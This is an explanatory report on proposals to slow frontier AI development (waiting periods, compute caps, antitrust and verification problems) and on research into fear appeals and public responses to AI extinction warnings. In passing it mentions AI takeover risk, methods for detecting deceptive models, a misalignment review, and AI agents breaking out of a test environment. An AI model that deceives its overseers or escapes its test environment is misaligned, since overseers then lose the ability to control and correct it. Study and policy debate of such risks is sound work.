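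A waiting period works better because it applies to every new model and directly limits AI's contribution to AI research. As an experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the AI Futures model. Even a long wait delays progress less than one might expect because researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime.

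| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic is doing it | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Amodei has proposed it | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research | AI Futures has proposed it | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

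The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies observe them throughout the period of rapid progress. Only the cap comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei thought would make a large difference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move most of it from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. The company in their example starts with 64 per cent of its computing power in capabilities research. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use it to agree on something more lasting.

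All four estimates come from one group, which expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically. If AI helps less than that, a waiting period will delay progress less, since the models it holds back would have contributed little. But progress would be slower anyway, so people would have more time to act even without a waiting period.

Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car in fog from 90 to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

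### Competition and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone can't delay the most advanced AI for long. Suppose the leader would build a dangerous system in 12 months and its nearest rival in 14. If the leader stops for six months, its less cautious rival builds the first dangerous system only two months later than the leader would have. This is why Amodei's second step requires companies to act together.

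Companies and governments have said they want to act in time. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, doubted that the rivals would easily agree. OpenAI has since promised to develop standards with its competitors "with or without government support".

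American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements tend to raise prices and deprive customers of better products. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look very similar. Amodei wrote that companies would need an exemption to coordinate their pace. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

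The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect their lead. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted that the companies were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could protect their profits as well as the public.

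Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than the argument over an exemption suggests. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that existing law already leaves companies several ways to work together on safety. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models, for instance, is very different from agreeing on a release date. Congress could also impose the same waiting period on every company, which would remove the need for a private agreement. The lack of a federal law is therefore a bigger obstacle than antitrust.

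### Checking compliance, and the problem of China

Any limit on AI development needs a measure that outsiders can check and companies can't easily cheat. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. More capable models usually have lower perplexity, so companies could agree not to build models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better.

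Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat on a perplexity limit. For example, a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being as dangerous as a model that broke it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still accept such a limit as one part of a larger set of rules.

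OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Such a document could cover dangers that no single number can measure. But Larsen and his co-authors think a written argument is even easier to manipulate than perplexity, and OpenAI admits it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

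Verification is even harder between countries. Inspectors would need to know how a rival state uses its most advanced chips, and that state would worry about giving away secrets. Lifland nevertheless thinks some agreement with China is probably unavoidable. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He complains that Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could be enough.

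Amodei wants an agreement, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline could help during an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's argument that the United States has enough advantage to take reasonable precautions now and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills in Congress that Amodei recommends for this purpose.

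### Who should set the pace?

Karpf thinks the companies should not set it at all. He grants that Amodei's concern is sincere, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei can revise any that hinder the company.

Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and can punish a bank that resists. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earned that much, he argues, the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and if they earned a fifth of it, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its misleading accounts.

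METR's October review called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment, which shows that an evaluator can criticise a company without having legal power over it. But METR can't make Anthropic act on the criticism. Amodei's November proposal partly answers Karpf's objection, because a company couldn't withdraw access that the law required. It would still matter who chose and paid the evaluators. The charge that everything Amodei proposes helps Anthropic is too strong, since a 60-day wait would set back the leading company at least as much as its rivals.

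Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to do more about frontier AI, and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He adds that liability alone isn't enough of an incentive, because a company can lose no more than everything it owns, however many people its model kills. He is less convinced by the thinking behind the proposed law, and doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe.

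### The case against a full pause

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and partly because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of that time were too simple for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Studying them would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He says today's models are "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment research.

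That last point supports a pause now at least as well as it supports a slower pace, because researchers could study today's models while nobody trained stronger ones. The argument from medicine is serious, but it also counts against Amodei's own target, because postponing critical capabilities by a year or two would probably delay some cures by about as long, whether companies stopped or only slowed down.

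The harder objection concerns China. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Under this plan, Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would limit how long the pause could last during the talks, but it wouldn't rule one out.

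## What does research on fear say about warnings without a remedy?

Ordinary readers can't put waiting periods, audits or treaties in place. For most of its readers, Coxon's thread therefore came close to alarm without action, meaning a public warning that describes a grave danger but no step its audience can take or demand. Critics of such warnings often assume that frightening people without giving them anything to do is useless or harmful. Psychologists have tested versions of that assumption since the 1950s by studying fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, mostly about smoking, disease and dangerous driving.

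### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Much of this research refers to the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004) describes two judgements that people make, one after the other.

People first judge the threat by asking themselves how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the harm seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message. If it seems both serious and likely, they become afraid and want to do something about it.

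People who feel threatened enough to respond then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who believe both try to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends. Those who doubt either one try to control their fear instead. They may deny the threat, avoid thinking about it, or turn against the message because they feel it is manipulating them.

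Suppose a smoker reads a leaflet about lung cancer. In the terms that *Extended parallel process model (EPPM) in evaluating lung Cancer risk perception* uses, she judges the severity ("Lung Cancer can kill me") and her own susceptibility, which is high because she smokes. If the leaflet also explains that quitting lowers the risk and gives the number of a clinic that helps people quit, she may call it if she believes it could help her. If the leaflet only describes the disease, and she has already failed to quit three times, she still feels the fear but sees no way to reduce the danger. She might throw the leaflet away, remind herself of an uncle who smoked until he was ninety, or decide that doctors enjoy frightening people. Any of these would make her feel better, but she would go on smoking.

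The idea that frightened people may attack the messenger is older than Witte's model. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes research from 1953 in which Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions: inattention, avoidance and aggression towards the communicator. Explaining the attacks on Coxon this way would be unfair to critics such as Krietzberg, whose objection was accurate. A theory about why people reject warnings is also not evidence about whether a particular warning is true.

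Allen and Witte expect people to rely on their past experience and existing beliefs when a message doesn't mention a remedy. The same thread could therefore affect readers very differently. A senator or an AI researcher may already know several things to do about a dangerous AI project, while Forlini's friend, the arts reporter, had to ask what to do.

### Does fear without a remedy backfire?

The claim that a frightening message must also reassure people about the remedy has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a message without that reassurance backfires, leaving people less willing to protect themselves than if they had never seen it. In the weak version, the message merely works less well. Coxon might have done better to say nothing if the strong version is true, but if only the weak one is, he missed a chance to make his warning more effective.

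Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier experiments, are relevant here. They report a message's effect in standard deviations, written as *d*, or as a correlation that can be converted to *d*. A *d* of 0.29 is small. It means that if we picked at random one person who saw the message and one who didn't, the first would be more persuaded about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

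*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, combined more than a hundred articles. The French version gives correlations between the strength of a fear appeal and people's responses, which convert to a *d* of about 0.28 for attitudes, 0.22 for intentions and 0.30 for behaviour. Stronger appeals also increased denial, avoidance and similar defensive reactions, with a *d* of about 0.41. Frightening messages therefore produced both responses in Witte's model, and the defensive one was slightly stronger.

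Defensive reactions were most common when the message was frightening and gave people little confidence in the remedy. Witte and Allen had expected fear to help mainly when efficacy was high, but low-efficacy messages were still more persuasive when the threat was strong than when it was mild. The statistical test of their expectation found nothing significant, perhaps because it included too few studies. They nevertheless advised health workers to use strong fear appeals only with an equally strong message about efficacy, and warned of a possible boomerang effect. Their data on persuasion support the advice better than the warning.

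Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, thought the field's results were inconsistent because many of its experiments were badly designed. They included only experiments that tested every combination of threat and efficacy levels and measured what people did, and six studies qualified. In these, more threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and more efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Practical advice did little for people who saw no reason to worry, so a warning can be necessary, though it isn't enough on its own.

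The largest of the three reviews, *Appealing to Fear* by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), had the most favourable results for fear. It combined 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was 0.29. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested many conditions under which theorists had predicted that fear would backfire, and found none in which it did so on average.

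| Meta-analysis | Evidence | With high efficacy or an efficacy statement | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* | More than 100 articles | Most persuasive | Somewhat persuasive, but the most defensive reactions |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies, all measuring behaviour | 0.31 | No effect of threat |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.43 | 0.21 |

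The findings in the table differ less than the tone of the debate suggests. None of the three found that frightening messages without efficacy made people behave worse on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a small positive effect. Peters and colleagues found none, but they had only six studies and could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.21. The evidence on persuasion therefore favours the weak version.

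### Why the researchers still disagree

In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) still call the belief in fear appeals false except in "specific, rare circumstances". Part of their argument, as Malouff summarises it in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, is that no convincing experiment shows fear working on people who lack confidence that they can change, and that smokers generally lack this confidence.

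This is a good objection, because Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether each *message* contained a statement about efficacy, and people can know what to do and feel able to do it without being told. Almost anyone can fasten a seat belt or turn up for a vaccination. Some of the messages without a statement probably worked because their audiences already had this knowledge and confidence. The average effect of 0.21 may therefore combine a larger effect on confident people with no effect, or a harmful one, on the rest.

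Individual experiments conflict. Among the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues list, a 2009 study by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella fits Witte's model almost perfectly. Fear had an effect of −0.01 on intentions when the message offered little efficacy and 0.81 when it offered a lot. A 1987 study of exercise by Sandra Wurtele and James Maddux found the opposite pattern. Fear had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy message and −0.11 with a message about people's ability to exercise. Each of the 1987 comparisons involved only 40 people, so much of the difference could be chance, but the contrast shows how people can find an experiment to support almost any view of fear appeals.

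People's attitudes change more easily than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of those articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference. Research on drivers is similar. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* combined 13 experiments with 3,044 people, in which threatening messages frightened drivers a great deal but had no significant effect on how they drove. These two results don't rule out effects on behaviour, which Tannenbaum and colleagues did find in their larger collection, but they do show that someone's fear, or even their stated intention to act, is weak evidence that they will.

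Both sides agree that telling people how to cope improves a warning. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, reviewed six earlier meta-analyses and concluded that coping information promotes protective action more than threatening information does. Tannenbaum and colleagues view fear appeals far more favorably, but also found that adding efficacy information roughly doubles the effect. In their 21 samples comparing highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, the difference in effect was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. If the same holds for AI, a campaigner who has already worried people would gain more by explaining what they can do than by making the danger sound worse.

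However, none of these experiments tested a warning that recommended no action. Tannenbaum and colleagues define a fear appeal as a message about the harm that will come to people who don't follow its recommendations. Even a leaflet with no statement about efficacy recommended something, such as quitting smoking. The figure of 0.21 therefore applies to messages that recommended an action without arguing that it was possible or effective. A message that recommends nothing may well do worse.

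### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is closer to AI risk than lung cancer is, because no individual can remove the danger alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared 11 messages and exercises that experts thought would encourage people to act, using 59,440 participants from 63 countries. Each participant completed one of the 11 or, in the control group, read a literary passage. The researchers then measured how strongly people believed in climate change, whether they supported climate policies, whether they would share climate information on social media and how much work they would do to plant trees.

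The last measure required effort. Participants searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight pages per participant, and planted 333,333 trees.

One of the 11 interventions used what Vlasceanu and colleagues call "doom and gloom" messaging about the consequences of climate change. Its effect depended heavily on which outcome they measured.

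| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|
| Sharing information | Rose by 12.1 per cent, the largest gain from any of the 11 |
| Support for climate policy | Fell among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate |
| Planting trees | Fell, whatever people had believed beforehand |

Gloomy messages made people share information, even people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. But the messages also made some of them less willing to support policies that would reduce the danger, and made people less willing to spend a few minutes doing something about it themselves. None of the three meta-analyses found this kind of backfire.

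Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the gloomy message may have made one person's tree planting seem futile against such an enormous problem. In Witte's terms, participants knew they could do the task but may have doubted that it would help. Another possible explanation is that people were tired. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, and participants may have had limited time. When the researchers adjusted for completion time, some of the negative effects remained, and five of the other messages appeared to increase planting. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall in planting came from hopelessness. The fall in policy support is harder to explain by tiredness, because answering those questions took little effort.

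Support for climate policy rose most, though by only 2.6 per cent, when people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. Like the gloomy message, this exercise reduced tree planting. Even specialists find such effects hard to predict. In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public forecast how each message would affect tree planting in the United States. Neither group's forecasts were more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that no message would have any effect.

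These results are a reason to be cautious about judging a warning by how many people see it. The gloomy climate message increased sharing more than any other response. A frightening post could spread widely while making many of its readers less inclined to act. View counts can't show whether Coxon's post had this effect.

### What happens when the danger doesn't arrive

A warning can also affect how people respond to the next one. The clearest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where there are thousands of warnings and people soon learn whether each was right. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings were false. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the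 share of false alarms went with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other differences between places, but they could not assign false alarms at random, so some of the difference in casualties may have another cause.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), suggests that giving probabilities can limit the damage from false alarms. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made little difference. Giving participants the probability of freezing helped more. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

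A forecaster who says that something will happen is wrong if it doesn't, but one who gives it a 10 per cent chance may still have been right. If ten separate warnings each accurately gave a 10 per cent chance, there would be about a 35 per cent chance that none of the events happened. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is therefore less likely to look like a false alarm than a flat prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030, provided that people remember the probability as well as the outcome. Some critics already accuse AI researchers of crying wolf.

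People who live through a real tornado learn that some warnings come true, which restores some of the trust lost to false alarms. Nobody would survive human extinction to learn the same lesson, so every extinction warning that people can look back on will have failed to come true, even if the probability behind it was accurate. People can see warnings about smaller, earlier harms come true. Someone who predicted in June 2026 that AI agents would soon break out of a test environment could point to evidence by the end of July.

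### How far this applies to AI

Most research on fear appeals is about personal choices. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, only 13 concerned the environment or society, and fear had an average effect of 0.24 in those. Well over half the samples were of university students, and the average participant was about 23. Fear may affect older people differently, and they vote more and hold most positions of power.

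Quitting lowers a smoker's own risk even if everyone else keeps smoking, whereas calling a legislator about AI lowers risk only if many others also call and the legislature then passes a law that works. Most people can easily make the call, but they lack a reason to think it would help, and a telephone number at the end of a warning doesn't give them one. A campaigner might do better to show that similar campaigns have succeeded, or that enough other people are already calling.

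The climate tournament provides some support for this. One of the 11 messages argued that collective action can be effective, and it increased support for climate policy among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately. But it did not increase tree planting, even after the adjustment for time. A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested a popular way of making the problem personal, telling people the size of their own carbon footprint. It didn't change what they did. Making people feel personally responsible for a collective danger doesn't seem to substitute for showing them a response that works.

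Covid-19 falls somewhere between the two kinds of threat, since people who wore masks or stayed at home protected others as well as themselves. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* applies Witte's model to the pandemic. Governments could recommend precautions that people could take the same day, and each person could see some benefit to themselves in taking them. The public has no equivalent precautions to take against AI risk.

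However, Coxon directed his main request at researchers inside the companies, who can refuse to work on a project, question their managers or resign. They have much more efficacy than an ordinary reader, so Witte's model predicts that a larger share of them would act on the danger. Some of what he wanted from them, such as signing a letter, also needed doing only once, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear had about twice the effect on one-off actions (0.43) as on repeated ones (0.21). A warning could therefore succeed with the researchers, who mattered most, even if it left millions of other readers anxious and passive.

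Finally, all these experiments measure a message's success by whether people do what it recommends. That is reasonable for smoking, because researchers know that quitting is good for smokers. Nobody knows as well whether most proposed AI laws would be good. If frightened voters demanded a bad law, as Lorenz feared they would, the warning would count as a success in such a study.

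## What have experiments with AI warnings found?

Research on smoking and climate change can only suggest how people will respond to warnings about AI. A few researchers and campaign groups have tested AI warnings directly. Some measured concern, meaning how likely or serious people think a danger is. Others measured support for regulation, and a few measured action, such as signing a petition or contacting a legislator. A message can do well on one measure and badly on another, as the gloomy climate message did.

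### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The largest set of experiments tested the distraction objection, a common complaint that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that this suits AI companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that made this complaint, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

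Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

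The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These changes are small, about 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's range. If the distraction objection were right, the same headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
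|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | +0.18 (five-point scale) | +0.12 (five-point scale), +0.14 (ten-point scale) |
| Their likelihood | +0.36 (ten-point scale) | +0.07 (ten-point scale) |
| Their impact | −0.42 (ten-point scale) | +0.11 (ten-point scale) |

Only the +0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The −0.42 narrowly missed significance and is the only result that supports the objection, but it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The +0.18 also shrank in that experiment and was no longer significant, so the results on immediate harms are mixed. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

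In all conditions, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the two about equal in impact, so some may have been picturing something milder than the end of humanity.

These experiments can't show what happens inside institutions. If a regulator with ten inspectors moves five of them to catastrophic risks, fewer remain to check hiring software for bias, however worried the public is about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that talk of existential risk diverts effort by increasing hype and investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made people worry about existential risk. But they accept that technology executives who resist regulation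 while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### Which warnings do people say they would act on?

Even if warnings about extinction don't weaken people's other concerns, they could be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The survey, run in October 2025, asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Each question showed four messages, and respondents chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact their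 representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's summary says that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

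This method measures which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Someone who would call her representative after reading any of the four messages must still name one as the least persuasive, so some themes will score below average even if every message is effective. The study also had no control group and didn't check whether anybody took action. Its results show that existential risk was less popular than the other themes, which doesn't establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that it "is not an effective theme" for engaging the public.

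With only three messages per theme, the results may also depend a good deal on wording. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme. People chose the theme's other two messages as best about as often as worst.

The study's focus groups weaken the result for jobs. Participants cared deeply about employment, but they rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A worker who picks the message about jobs as the most motivating might therefore take a course instead of contacting a legislator.

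Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak results for existential risk: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

They also want to reduce catastrophic risks, and they hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to independent audits and safety tests that help with both. But they admit that such a campaign could end with only age restrictions on chatbots. A message about children could therefore prompt more calls to legislators than one about extinction, yet do less to prevent loss of control of AI.

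### The British trial and Andrew Ng's summary

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng opposes this kind of message testing. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that look for whatever message will turn the public against AI. He describes a large study by a British group in which the extinction message "largely failed" and messages about warfare and the environment did better. He adds that job loss and harm to children also motivate people to act.

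Ng doesn't name the study, but he credits the AI Panic newsletter for pointing him to it. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, *AI PANIC*, shows a post about the study *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* The results match those of a trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, so this is almost certainly the study he meant.

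The trial, published in March 2026, was randomised and preregistered. Researchers had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On the index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index appears to compare the harms with one another, so the score of 14 for extinction doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act, or that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to act.

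Ng is right about extinction and the environment. His remark about jobs and children fits the British trial less well, because jobs came well behind the environment and the trial did not cover children's use of AI companions. It fits the American survey better, because jobs and children ranked highest there. That survey had no messages about the environment, so its results don't really conflict with the trial's on which harm motivates people most. Extinction motivated people least in both studies.

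By the end of the British trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but we can't tell from the total how many would have signed without reading anything. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. If anger causes people to act, making them more afraid of extinction may achieve little. But people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier to begin with.

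Campaigners who warn about AI test their messages, and so do other groups. In *Persuasion with Precision*, written for the consultancy Teneo, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) used a randomised trial to find out which arguments about AI change attitudes in Britain. Tests like these show which claims persuade people, but false claims can be as persuasive as true ones.

### Warnings that come with a proposal

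Making people more worried doesn't necessarily change what they want from government. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

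A small pilot study by Wilson was more encouraging for campaigners. After reading a three-minute article explaining superintelligence, 52 per cent of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But these figures rely on readers' own reports of how their views had changed, and some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

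Neither study paired a warning with a detailed set of proposals. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard both. In July and August the research firm played messages to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The messages began with present problems, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with six policies:

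- government testing of AI systems
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

In the first round, participants supported the six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners for those policies may not need to persuade anyone that AI could kill everybody. Conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy, preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

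In the first round, Engagious also cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". This suggests that Coxon might have persuaded more people by describing the attack than by reporting what AI developers privately believe.

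However, Engagious gives no sample size and didn't assign people to the two versions at random. It also changed other parts of the script, such as adding an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction, so the account of Hugging Face may not explain all of the improvement. Because every group heard the proposals, the tests can't show whether including them made the warning more effective.

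*UK Compass* tested five policy messages in a similar way in Britain. The strongest stated who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. That is close to what Forlini wanted from Coxon, but participants were rating how persuasive the messages sounded.

Support for regulation is already so high that a warning can't raise it much. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 American adults, 89 per cent wanted companies to disclose safety-test results, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. But people can support a policy without caring much about it. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

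A specific proposal may still change which policy people choose. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when respondents could choose standards instead. Adding an option to a poll nearly always takes some support from the others, so part of that fall is unsurprising. But the result fits Lorenz's fear that frightened people will back a blunt measure, and suggests that some would prefer a more careful one if somebody proposed it.

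### Do worried people feel able to do anything?

Witte's model predicts that a warning will work badly on people who think they can't do anything about the danger. The surveys suggest that many people feel this way about AI, though none measured this directly. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults reported by King's College London, 70 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Yet 42 per cent said they deliberately limited their use of it, mostly because of privacy and security. Limiting their use gave them something to do about those concerns, but it does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

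Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the five-country survey saw AI as something that happens to them. Forty-two per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. In the American focus groups, some liberals who supported regulation expected companies to flout it or the government to enforce it badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" She had heard six proposals and still doubted they would work, so people may not believe in a remedy even when a warning includes one.

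None of these surveys asked people who fear an AI catastrophe whether they think contacting a legislator would help. People's ability to avoid AI in their own lives may not match their confidence in political action. For example, someone who can't avoid AI at work might still believe that a law could control it.

### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody seems to have tested the central claim in the argument over Coxon, that a warning about extinction does less good, or more harm, without a practical proposal. A fair test would randomly assign people to read the warning alone, the proposal alone, both or neither. Researchers would then count how many people in each group contacted a legislator, and count again some months later.

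Such a test would be expensive because few people contact legislators. If 2 per cent of one group did so and 3 per cent of another, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would require more than 15,000 people, and testing whether the proposal changed the effect of the warning would require even more.

Petitions are easier to study because more people sign them. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured real signatures on the petition site Change.org in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but the experiment was about AI's effect on jobs. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article does not report the result.

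The experiments also tested the general public, usually with a single message and questions soon afterwards. They don't show how years of warnings affect people, or how warnings affect the researchers inside AI companies to whom Coxon addressed his main request.

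## What harm has alarm about AI been shown to do?

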